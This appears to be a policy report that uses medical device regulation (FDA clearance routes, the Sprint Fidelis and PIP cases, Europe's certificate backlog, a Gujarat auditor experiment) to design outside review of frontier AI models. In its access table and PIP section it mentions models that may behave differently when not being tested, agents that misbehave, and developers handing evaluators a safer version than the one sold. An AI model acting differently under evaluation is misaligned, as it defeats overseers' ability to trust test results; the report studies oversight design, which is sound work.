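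In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated drift in diagnostic software. They tracked sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears. Each proposed update made one measure 2.5 percentage points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that worsened alternated from one update to the next. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% after about nine updates when the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, but ended at 77.9% when the rule used the first version as a fixed reference.

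A fixed reference can also be too easy to beat. In another simulation, the software started with a sensitivity of about 70%, and the proposed updates improved for a while before alternating between decline and improvement. The rule that compared each update with the first version approved many of the declines, because even a bad update could match that weak version, and sensitivity ended at 75%. It ended at 80% under a stricter rule that compared each update with every version approved so far. But when every proposed update was a real improvement, the stricter rule's average sensitivity over the whole run was about 75%, compared with 79% under a rule that approved everything at once.

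These results assume that the patient population stays the same. The stricter rule did badly when the better of two versions quickly became the worse one, which could also happen with AI models because attackers constantly change their methods. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules for the updates in between. Frontier models change so fast that they would need full reviews more often.

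US device rules compare changes with a reference that stays fixed only until the next clearance. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the maker of a 510(k) device first judges for itself whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If not, it records the change and does not file a new submission. In earlier guidance, the FDA told makers to compare each change with the most recently cleared device, not with the last modified one. Makers should also assess several changes together, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a summary of the 2017 guidance by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. But because every new clearance resets the reference, Penumbra's catheters could change gradually over a dozen clearances.

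### The Sprint Fidelis lead

Devices can also drift after a strict first review. When a maker changes a PMA device, it files one of five types of supplement, and only the "panel-track" type requires clinical data. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* counted 10,776 supplements to 373 devices that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2019, of which only 132 (1.2%) were panel-track. About two-thirds were notices of manufacturing changes, such as a new way of sterilising parts, and these seldom need a clinical trial. But 61% of the design changes went through a route meant for minor changes, even though design was the most common cause of recalls.

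Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis was a lead, the wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. If a lead breaks, the defibrillator may fail to give a needed shock or give shocks for no reason. The FDA approved the Sprint Fidelis as a "180-day" supplement to a device from the mid-1990s. This type of supplement covers major design changes but doesn't require clinical data. Rome and colleagues found new clinical data in only 15 of the 64 supplements of this type that the FDA approved for heart implants from 2010 to 2012.

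The lead went on sale in March 2005 and soon became Medtronic's best-selling defibrillator lead, largely because it was thin. Doctors implanted more than 268,000 of these leads. By March 2007, doctors were reporting failures, according to NEJM Clinician (2007). The failure rate was no higher than for other leads, but the wires were breaking in an unusual place. An alarm based only on the overall failure rate would have missed this early sign, so a regulator tracking AI incidents should record how a model failed as well as how often.

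Medtronic recalled the lead in October 2007. Medical Xpress (2014) reported hundreds of failures and five deaths. In the same article, Redberg complains that companies often submit changes one supplement at a time, which makes the total change harder for a reviewer to see.

Across all 373 devices, each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of any recall and a 32% higher risk of a class I recall. This does not prove that the changes caused the recalls, because a widely used device may have more changes and more recalls, and a maker may change a device because it is already failing. Supplements also bring useful advances into patient care quickly, according to Kramer, who worked on the count of heart implants (Medical Xpress, 2014).

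### Updates to AI-enabled devices

Of the 1,430 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) were cleared through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

Many updates to AI-enabled medical devices add new abilities. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 416 devices and found that makers had reported at least one update to the FDA for 101 of them. Makers reported retraining on new data for only six of the 101, while 55 gained a new prediction task. For example, one product that had detected fractures only in wrists could now detect them in ankles and elbows too. For 22 devices, the documents mentioned a change to the model without specifying it. The study could not count changes that makers made without a submission.

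Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of retraining. They trained a model on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect a collapsed lung, then retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from a hospital in Maryland. They scored the model by the chance that it ranked a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. After retraining, the score rose from 0.782 to 0.850 at the Maryland hospital but fell from 0.878 to 0.610 at the Boston hospital. A developer that tested the update only at the Maryland hospital would have called it a success. Better retraining methods might have reduced the loss, but the developer would have to repeat the Boston test to find out.

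Since December 2022, makers have been able to get some changes approved in advance. Under the U.S. Code, a maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without another submission. The device must be safe and effective without these changes, and the FDA can set performance requirements for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the planned changes, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. Plans are available for 510(k), De Novo and PMA devices.

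These plans avoid the main weakness of the EU exemption, because the regulator agrees to the limits before the company makes the change. The law also prevents one source of drift by allowing only the version from before the planned changes to serve as a predicate for a later device. However, Feng and colleagues noted that a company benefits from listing as many future changes as the FDA will allow.

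A change plan for an AI model would work best for predictable changes. A developer could plan to retrain its filter against cyberattacks every month and release the new filter only if it blocked at least as many attacks as the one outsiders had tested. But the developer could not list in advance the abilities that a larger training run might produce.

### Keeping the exemption narrow

A regulator can prevent most drift by requiring each update to match the last version that outsiders tested in full. On every safety measure, the update would also have to match the best score of any version released since, so that developers couldn't use a weak starting point to excuse a later decline. The rule needs to allow for chance, because in a test with 1,000 dangerous requests, a model with a true refusal rate of 95% will usually score between about 93.6% and 96.4%.

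A model should stop serving as a reference once someone finds a serious fault in it. Medical devices descended from recalled predicates were about six times as likely to have a class I recall, so outsiders should promptly check any newer model that relied on the faulty one. The Code's six months is too long for this, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 was in use in June 2026 and the company had assessed Mythos 5.2 by November. If the developer repairs the fault and an outsider confirms the repair, the model could become a reference again.

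Limiting the number of consecutive exempted updates helps with faults that no test measures, like the one in the JET 7 catheter. A regulator could require a full outside review after three exempted updates or six months, whichever comes first. If each update scored 3% lower than the last, the third would still keep about 91% of the original score. The number three is arbitrary, and the device record does not clearly support a limit, since devices with older predicates had slightly fewer recalls.

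New abilities should end the exemption even if the scores on the old tests haven't changed. The Code requires a new assessment before release if a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training or new tools, but the developer decides which changes are material. A regulator could instead list events that always count as material, such as the first time a model can operate other people's computers, or its first success on a dangerous task that the reference model always failed. Evaluators should then repeat the old safety tests along with the new ones, because a model can lose a safeguard while gaining an ability, just as the X-ray model got worse in Boston while improving in Maryland.

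## Setting cut-offs when reviewers are scarce

If more models qualify for outside review than reviewers can examine, a regulator has to raise the cut-off, make developers wait or find more reviewers. The FDA has faced the same choice with devices. The number of 510(k) submissions pending at year-end rose from 1,052 in 2005 to 1,823 in 2011, as Gaffney (2012) reports in *Shuren's Senate Testimony Yields Wealth of Insight*.

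### Sorting submissions three ways

Zhalechian and colleagues designed a policy that would let FDA experts concentrate on the submissions hardest to judge. A statistical model estimates the chance that a device will be recalled, using only what the FDA knows when the maker applies. The FDA would accept devices whose estimated risk is below a low threshold, reject those above a high one, and send the rest to an expert committee. Staff would still briefly check the automatic recommendations.

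The model has 17 inputs, including the medical specialty, the maker's country, whether the device sustains life, and the ages and recall histories of its predicates. Recent recalls of predicates were among the strongest predictors. The data cover 31,904 submissions from 2008 to 2020, of which 3,293 (10.3%) led to a recall by the end of 2021. The researchers trained the model on 70% of the submissions and tested it on the rest.

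They measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking score Wu and colleagues used for chest X-rays. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.78 in cross-validation on the training data and 0.76 on the test devices. When a device with a recall is paired with one without, the model gives the wrong device the higher risk score about one time in four.

Let f be a device's predicted risk, ℓ the low threshold and h the high one. The policy chooses ℓ and h to minimise

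λ × P(f ≤ ℓ, given a recall) + (1 − λ) × P(f ≥ h, given no recall)

The first probability is the share of devices with a later recall that the FDA would accept without full review. The other is the share of devices without a recall that it would reject. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the first error matters compared with the other. The thresholds must satisfy 0 ≤ ℓ ≤ h ≤ 1 and three further constraints:

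- P(f ≥ h, given a recall) ≥ a. The FDA rejects at least a share a of the devices that later have a recall.
- P(f ≤ ℓ, given no recall) ≥ b. It accepts at least a share b of the others without full review.
- P(ℓ < f < h) ≤ ρ. The experts receive at most a share ρ of all submissions.

Without these constraints, it would be best to send almost everything to the experts, because the formula counts errors only in automatic decisions. The cap on workload forces the thresholds closer together, so the FDA has to accept more of the risky devices or reject more of the harmless ones. With this model, no pair of thresholds rejects 70% of the devices with a recall and also accepts 70% of those without.

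In the main example, a and b are 0.3, ρ is 0.6 and λ is 0.8. λ alone gives a ratio of four to one, but devices without a recall are almost nine times as common as those with one, so accepting one device that is later recalled counts about as much as rejecting 35 that are not.

### Checking the result

The thresholds came out at 0.060 and 0.177. Zhalechian and colleagues report that the experts' workload fell by 40.5% and the recall rate improved by 32.9%. The policy rejected 12.1% of submissions. Rejections of devices with a later recall made up 3.4 percentage points of that, and rejections of devices without one made up 8.7. Their percentages imply roughly these counts for the 9,572 test submissions:

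| Decision | Later recall | No recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 88 | 2,635 | 2,723 (28.4%) |
| Send to experts | 575 | 5,116 | 5,691 (59.5%) |
| Reject | 325 | 833 | 1,158 (12.1%) |
| All submissions | 988 | 8,584 | 9,572 |

The paper's headline figures add up, but its description of two others does not. It says that 8.9% of the accepted devices will have a recall and that 9.7% of the rejected ones will not. Rejected devices with a recall would then make up 10.9% of all submissions (12.1% × 0.903), but only 10.3% of submissions had a recall. The numbers work only if 8.9% is the share of devices with a recall that the policy accepts, and 9.7% is the share of devices without one that it rejects. In fact, 3.2% of the accepted devices had a recall. A regulator who took the paper's description literally would think about 90% of rejections were right, when 72% of the rejected devices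 had no recall.

The 32.9% improvement is the share of recalled devices that the policy would have kept off the market (325 of 988), not the reduction in the recall rate. Among the devices that would still go on sale, that rate falls from 10.3% to 7.9%, a relative reduction of about 24%.

The data contain only devices that the FDA cleared, because the agency keeps its refusals, about 5% of submissions, confidential. Zhalechian and colleagues therefore assume that the experts clear every device they receive. This means the experts never prevent a recall, so the results look better when experts see fewer devices. Raising the cap on their workload from 60% to 80% lowers the improvement in the recall rate from 32.9% to 19.9%. With no experts, a single threshold would improve the recall rate by 90.5% but reject 71.6% of submissions. The three-way policy beats any single threshold in a separate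 analysis, which assumes that lighter workloads and risk scores make the experts better at spotting bad devices, but nobody has tested that assumption.

The missing refusals also matter because the policy might accept a device that the FDA would have refused, which is the most worrying error. The researchers added simulated refusals to the test data and still found an improvement of 23.9% to 30.8%. But the simulated refusals were all above the 60th percentile of predicted risk, and the policy accepts only about the lowest 28%. The test could not detect this error because the policy would never have accepted any of the simulated refusals.

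The model might also perform worse in real use because the researchers split the data at random, not by date. It could therefore learn from devices newer than the ones it was tested on, which the FDA could not do. Scoring devices partly by the maker's country may also be unfair. American makers get higher risk scores, and Zhalechian and colleagues suspect this partly reflects more frequent inspections. A company could then have its device rejected because makers in its country are inspected more often.

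### Why the policy does not transfer to frontier models

Nobody could train a similar model on frontier AI, because there are far too few AI systems and no recall history to learn from. A record without disasters would also be weak evidence of safety. After 50 releases without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that it was below 0.4% would take about 750 such releases, and the early ones would be weak evidence about the latest.

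The policy also gives every recall the same weight. That is tolerable when a regulator handles thousands of devices and most failures do limited harm. With AI, one failure could do more damage than all the others combined, so a policy that made few errors could still accept the model responsible for most of the harm.

A regulator can still use part of the design. It should take reviewers' limited time into account when it sets the cut-offs, and spend most of that time on cases where review could change the decision. But a high risk score for an AI model should lead to a full review rather than a refusal, since the score would rest mainly on judgement.

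### A break-even rule

A simpler rule needs only four estimates. A model goes to outside review when

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw the developer's tests missed, and d is the chance that outside review finds the flaw and gets it fixed. L is the loss if the flaw stays, and C is the cost of the review, including the cost of delay. The left side is the loss the review is expected to prevent.

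Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.5, L is $10 billion and C is $20 million. The review is worth its cost if p is above 0.4%, or one in 250, because $20 million ÷ (0.5 × $10 billion) = 0.004. The table changes one number at a time.

| Illustrative case | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| d = 0.5, L = $10 billion, C = $20 million | 0.4% |
| Weak review: d = 0.1 | 2% |
| Smaller loss: L = $1 billion | 4% |
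| Larger loss: L = $100 billion | 0.04% |
| Costly review: C = $200 million | 4% |

A weak review prevents less harm for the same money, so a model must be more dangerous to justify one. If reviewers can only repeat the developer's tests, or cannot delay a release, d may be close to zero and even a dangerous model would fall below the cut-off for review. In that case, it makes more sense to improve the review than to skip it.

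A developer using the same rule would order too few reviews, because most of the loss falls on other people. If it expected to pay only 5% of the damage, its break-even point would be 8% instead of 0.4%. It would also have a reason to underestimate p, so the regulator should make the estimate.

### When the probability is uncertain

Nobody will know p to a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The most likely value is well below the 0.4% cut-off, but the average is 0.59% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%). If the other estimates stay the same, the decision depends on the average, and the expected benefit of review is $29.5 million. The model should go to review even though the assessor thinks it is probably safe enough without it.

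Uncertainty does not always justify review. If the higher value were 2% instead of 5%, the average would be 0.29% and the review would no longer be worth $20 million. Because the decision depends heavily on the higher value, an assessor should give a range and the reasons for its upper end, not just a best guess.

A short outside test before deciding can be better than either choice. Suppose the test costs $1 million and reliably shows which of the two original values of p is right. The regulator would then pay for a full review only in the 5% case, where it prevents an expected loss of $250 million at a cost of $20 million. That case occurs one time in ten, so testing first has an expected net benefit of $22 million (0.1 × $230 million − $1 million), compared with $9.5 million for reviewing the model straight away. A real test would be less reliable, so the gain would be smaller. Testing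 first is the AI equivalent of sorting devices three ways. Clear cases go straight to full review or to the developer's own testers, and doubtful ones get a short test first.

When there are too few reviewers to cover every model, the regulator also has to compare models. Suppose the reviewers have 12 weeks free. Reviewing one model would take all 12 weeks and prevent an expected loss of $60 million, while reviewing two others would take four weeks each and prevent expected losses of $40 million and $30 million. If the reviews cost about the same per week, it is better to review the latter two, which would prevent $70 million in expected losses and leave four weeks free. The regulator should therefore rank models by net benefit per week of review, not by danger alone.

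The formula is not useful when the possible loss is extreme. If L were $10 trillion, the break-even p would be one in 250,000, and no test could show whether a model's p was above or below that. The regulator should therefore require review for capabilities with the highest severity score, without trying to estimate p. The formula is more useful for borderline cases and for deciding which reviews to do first.

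### What review costs device makers

The best-known estimate of what device review costs comes from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010), an industry survey answered by 204 American device companies.

| Average reported by the companies | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost from concept to clearance or approval | $31 million | $94 million |
| Part spent on stages linked to the FDA | $24 million | $75 million |
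| Spending for each extra month in the 510(k) or PMA process | over $520,000 | over $740,000 |
| Time from first contact with the FDA to decision | 31 months | 54 months |
| Time for the same or an equivalent device in Europe | 7 months | 11 months |

The companies also said that their devices reached American patients an average of two years later than European patients. That delay harms patients if the device works but protects them if it doesn't.

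These figures probably overstate the cost of a typical review. Two industry groups, one for device makers and one for venture capital firms, supported the survey and recruited most of the companies. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method. The 31-month figure comes from only 15 companies that had contacted the FDA before they applied. Makower and colleagues acknowledge that companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond, although some others stayed away because they feared retribution from the FDA. They add that the respondents were probably working on new technologies that needed clinical data. An FDA spokesman objected that the survey "compared apples to oranges", because companies approach the FDA earlier in a device's development than they approach European regulators (FDAnews, *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation*,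 2010). Sertkaya, Jessup and DeVries (2019) found only one other study that estimated the costs of the PMA process, so there is little to check these figures against.

The $24 million and $75 million include clinical trials, some of which a careful company would run anyway, so they overstate the cost of review itself. The monthly figures are more useful for estimating C because they measure what a company spends while it waits.

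Zhalechian and colleagues estimate that the three-way policy would save about $1.7 billion a year in replacement costs, but they leave out what wrong rejections would cost makers. They argue that patients would lose little, since a similar device is usually on sale already. The savings in the test data were about $5.5 billion. If each of the 833 wrong rejections cost the maker $520,000 a month, a delay of about 13 months would cancel those savings. The typical maker probably spends less than the companies in the survey, which would make the break-even delay longer. But the savings are probably too high, because the estimate counts every recalled unit as needing replacement, and many recalls only correct a device.

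Delay could cost an AI developer much more. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a year. A month's delay would postpone about $83 million of sales, and adding that to the $20 million review would raise the break-even p to about 2%. But many customers would use an older model or a competitor's in the meantime, so a regulator should count as a loss to society only the extra benefit the new model would have given them, rather than all the postponed sales.

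Companies cause some of the delay. Shuren told Congress in 2011 that more than half of applications for conventional devices lacked key information, according to Medical Xpress (2011). A year later he said the FDA had to ask for more information on 75% of 510(k) submissions, Gaffney reports. A regulator could reduce C without weakening the review by publishing a list of required documents and starting the clock only when the file is complete.

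### Europe's queue for device certificates

The European Union's stricter Medical Device Regulation created more work than reviewers could do. It required makers to get new certificates for many devices that were already on sale. These certificates come from reviewers called notified bodies, which the makers choose and pay. As of November 2022, more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire, according to *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022). The notified bodies had issued about 2,000 new ones.

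The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives running totals since the notified bodies began work under the new rules:

| Date | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 31 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37 |
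| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 53 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

By February 2026, applications exceeded certificates by nearly 15,000, but this difference doesn't measure the queue, because makers withdrew some applications, notified bodies refused others, and one application can lead to several certificates. A few bodies also changed how they count, which explains the small drop in applications at the end of the data. About 30% of the applications (9,724) were for changes to devices that already had a new certificate, so updates can take up much of a reviewer's time after the first review.

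Getting a certificate is slow when a notified body has to examine both the product and the maker's quality system. Of the bodies that have issued such certificates, 51% take 13 to 18 months and another 31% take 19 to 24. These times exclude the wait for the maker and the notified body to sign a contract, which is usually up to two months.

A shortage of reviewers only partly explains the delays. In February 2026, 14 of the 52 notified bodies said that more than half of their applications arrived complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, which summarises an earlier round of the survey, attributes 58% of the time to the maker and 42% to the notified body. On those figures, doubling the reviewers' speed would shorten an 18-month process by less than four months. Notified bodies attributed only 30 refusals to a lack of resources, compared with 131 to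 incomplete files. But refusals are a poor measure of scarcity, because an overloaded reviewer can make applicants wait instead of refusing them.

Capacity was also uneven. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' own association, covers 41 notified bodies. Two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. An AI regulator that counted the approved reviewers would therefore learn little about how many reviews they could finish.

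The EU responded to the shortage partly by giving makers more time. Until it relaxed the deadlines, notified bodies were under pressure to do more assessments than their resources allowed, according to Citeline's *Latest Numbers Show How MDR And IVDR Certificates Are Growing*. The extension prevented many certificates from expiring at once, but it also let older devices stay on sale without the stricter review. The workload then fell, and RAPS reports that notified bodies had reduced their staff. It also reports that the number of certificates doubled in 2023 and again in 2024, but grew by only 45% in 2025. A single deadline for a whole industry can therefore cause a shortage of reviewers followed by staff cuts. An AI regulator could avoid some of this by requiring review of the most dangerous capabilities first and adding the others in stages.

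The EU may now reduce the demand for reviews as well. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax the classification of some devices, end the fixed five-year renewal of certificates and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament is due to vote on the proposal in December 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports. Ending fixed renewals could free reviewers for riskier work, but only if they can see which devices are causing problems. A trade group has asked for notified bodies to have access to the EU's device database for this purpose, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

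Long queues also form before reviewers are fully booked. Suppose a team can finish ten reviews a year, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait before a review starts is about five months with eight requests a year, about 11 months with nine, and nearly two years with 9.5. A regulator should therefore leave perhaps a fifth of its reviewers' time unbooked, although that looks wasteful in a quiet year. It should also cap the number of reviews. The three-way policy instead caps the share of models that go to review, and under a 60% cap the experts' workload could double if submissions doubled.

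The regulator also has to say in advance what happens when a review is late. Letting every model go on sale after a fixed deadline would give developers a reason to submit risky models when reviewers are busiest. But if every model had to wait for its review, a shortage of reviewers would delay harmless products too. A reasonable compromise is to let a model with an overdue review go on sale only if none of its capabilities has the highest score for severity or for harm to bystanders.

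## Choosing the reviewer and what the reviewer may see

Once a regulator decides that a model needs outside review, someone has to choose the reviewer, pay for the work and decide what the reviewer may see. Today the developer usually does all three. The main options differ in who chooses and pays the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Who chooses | Who pays | Existing example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
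| Evaluator of the developer's choice | Developer | Developer, or a charity | Most outside tests of frontier models | A harsh report may cost the evaluator its next invitation |
| Accredited private body | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Europe's notified bodies for medical devices | The developer can still look for the most lenient body on the list |
| Assigned evaluator | Regulator | Developers, through a fee or common fund | Some reviews of British financial firms | The regulator may assign someone who lacks the right expertise |
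| Public institute | Government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The UK's AI Security Institute | Political pressure and slow hiring |

Accreditation alone can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it leaves the competent ones dependent on the companies they judge. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will approve evaluation organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require any developer to use an approved organisation.

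### How nine other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, all American except for the EU's audits of large online platforms. The American regimes include those for aircraft certification, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The paper uses "audit" broadly, to cover both testing a model and checking a company's compliance. Every audit has three steps (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it), and different people can do each one.

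Their logic for deciding who should do what also has three steps:

1. Judge how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the product could badly harm third parties, if the risks are uncertain, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the evidence is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
2. Ask who has the staff, expertise and access to do the work, or could build them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
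3. Assign each part of the audit to the people whose strengths fit it.

In aviation, where all of these factors favour government involvement, public bodies help develop the tests and collect and judge the evidence. For radio devices, which are numerous and rarely dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body mostly checks the auditors.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in tests that concern critical risks and need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could run standard benchmarks, security audits and audits of company procedures, with a public body overseeing them. Under this division, a public institute or specialists it appoints would test whether a model can help design a new pathogen, partly because the results could help an attacker. A private auditor could check whether the developer had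 followed its own safety framework.

This logic comes from observing who audits what. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits work. They assume that an arrangement is effective when the auditor's strengths suit the industry, but an unsuitable arrangement can last for decades, as the FDA's did for metal-on-metal hips.

The logic also doesn't determine how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on conditions such as uncertainty, potential harm and market concentration. Finance averaged 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on the assumptions. The method therefore leads to a mostly private system for people who think AI resembles finance and a mostly public one for those who think it resembles nuclear power.

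### An experiment with independent auditors

Better evidence on independence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, many polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm they hire and pay. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, capped each team at 15 factories a year and barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

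Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their study covered 473 factories. They had randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
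- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

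The researchers also had the colleges check some factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for fine particles in the air as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors had also put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new rules reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

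The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, factories could still bribe them. Checks would do little if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency, and assigned auditors would still do incomplete work if their fee didn't cover the cost of a full audit. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part might get none of the benefit.

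Some conditions in Gujarat will be hard to reproduce for AI. Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model gives an attacker "meaningful" help. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish factories for violations the auditors found. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about 10% of the factories at least once. Honest reports about AI models might not change developers' behaviour if nobody could act on them.

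Random checks are also weaker when there are few products to check. If each review has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsified readings at ten factories would have about an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8^10), while an evaluator who was too lenient with two AI models would have a 64% chance (0.8^2). For frontier models, a regulator should probably have a second team repeat part of every full review.

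### Two precedents from medical devices

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland, which PIP had chosen and paid, certified its quality system. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone.

According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. The court ruled that EU law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs that a device broke the rules.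 The EU's newer device regulation requires a surprise visit at least once every five years.

The PIP case is weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment. PIP deceived its certifier, but it might also have deceived a government inspector who announced every visit and did not check the invoices. The case is better evidence about access, because it shows that a reviewer who sees only what a company has prepared can be honest and still certify a dangerous product. Similarly, an AI developer could give evaluators a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells. Evaluators should be able to confirm that the two versions are identical, or repeat some tests through an ordinary customer account.

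The FDA's third-party review programme lets makers send some 510(k) submissions to an accredited outside reviewer of their choice. It has had no comparable scandal, perhaps because Congress kept it narrow. When Congress wrote the programme into law in 1997, it excluded class III devices, permanent implants, life-sustaining devices and any device that needed clinical data. It later relaxed some of these limits, but not the one on class III devices.

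That division of work fits the logic of Stein and colleagues, since private reviewers handle familiar devices and government staff review the dangerous ones. But FDA staff often repeated the private reviews, which removed much of the point of paying an outsider, and in 2018 the agency published a plan to stop routine re-reviews. Repeating the full review is wasteful for routine products, but a regulator that stops checking has to trust reviewers whom the makers choose. Random checks like Gujarat's are a sensible middle course for light reviews of AI models.

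### Letting developers pay without letting them choose

Developers can pay for outside review without having power over the reviewer, as device makers do when they pay the FDA's fees.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for private AI evaluators. One body would decide which organisations are qualified. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from developers in advance, choose an evaluator for each job and pay it. Fees would rise with the expected amount of work. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating doubtful tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Evaluators could not sell advice to companies they evaluate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) likewise proposes one institution to accredit and fund evaluators.

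The fees have to be compulsory. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, through a trust that it can't take back. The trust started with $130 million for six years. This protects the board for a while if its decisions displease Meta, but the board will eventually need more money, and Meta can choose not to provide it.

A flat fee does not remove an evaluator's conflict of interest if the developer chooses the evaluator. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluation groups. The letter opposes any payment that depends on the findings and says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. An evaluator could meet both conditions and still soften a report in the hope of another contract.

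Money is also only one source of dependence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's more detailed independence standard for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers at AI companies. He adds that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence evaluators. This affects unpaid evaluators too, since a nonprofit that studies frontier models can't do its work if developers stop giving it access. If a regulator assigned the evaluators and the law guaranteed them access, developers could no longer influence them this way. Job offers would remain a problem, but requiring evaluators to wait before joining a company they had reviewed would help.

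### What an evaluator needs to see

An evaluator can't contradict a developer by using only evidence that the developer selected. What else it needs depends on the claim.

| Developer's claim | What an evaluator would need to test it |
|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Many attempts with the evaluator's own prompts, on the version that customers will get |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without safeguards, good tools, and time to improve the prompts |
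| The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | The model's internal workings, and records of ordinary use |
| Staff would catch an agent that misbehaved | Monitoring logs, the agents' permissions, and interviews with staff |

In black-box testing, the reviewer uses only the model's inputs and outputs, as a customer would, which can be enough to check the first claim. White-box testing examines the model's internal workings, and grey-box testing falls between the two. The last claim is about the company, so even full access to the model would not be enough to check it.

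Time limits what an evaluator can find, however good the access. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, and the evaluator can do 1,000 runs a day. The evaluator has about a 39% chance of seeing it within five days and about an 86% chance within 20. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results on very tight timelines.

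Reviewers need to talk to a company's staff, even if they have its documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

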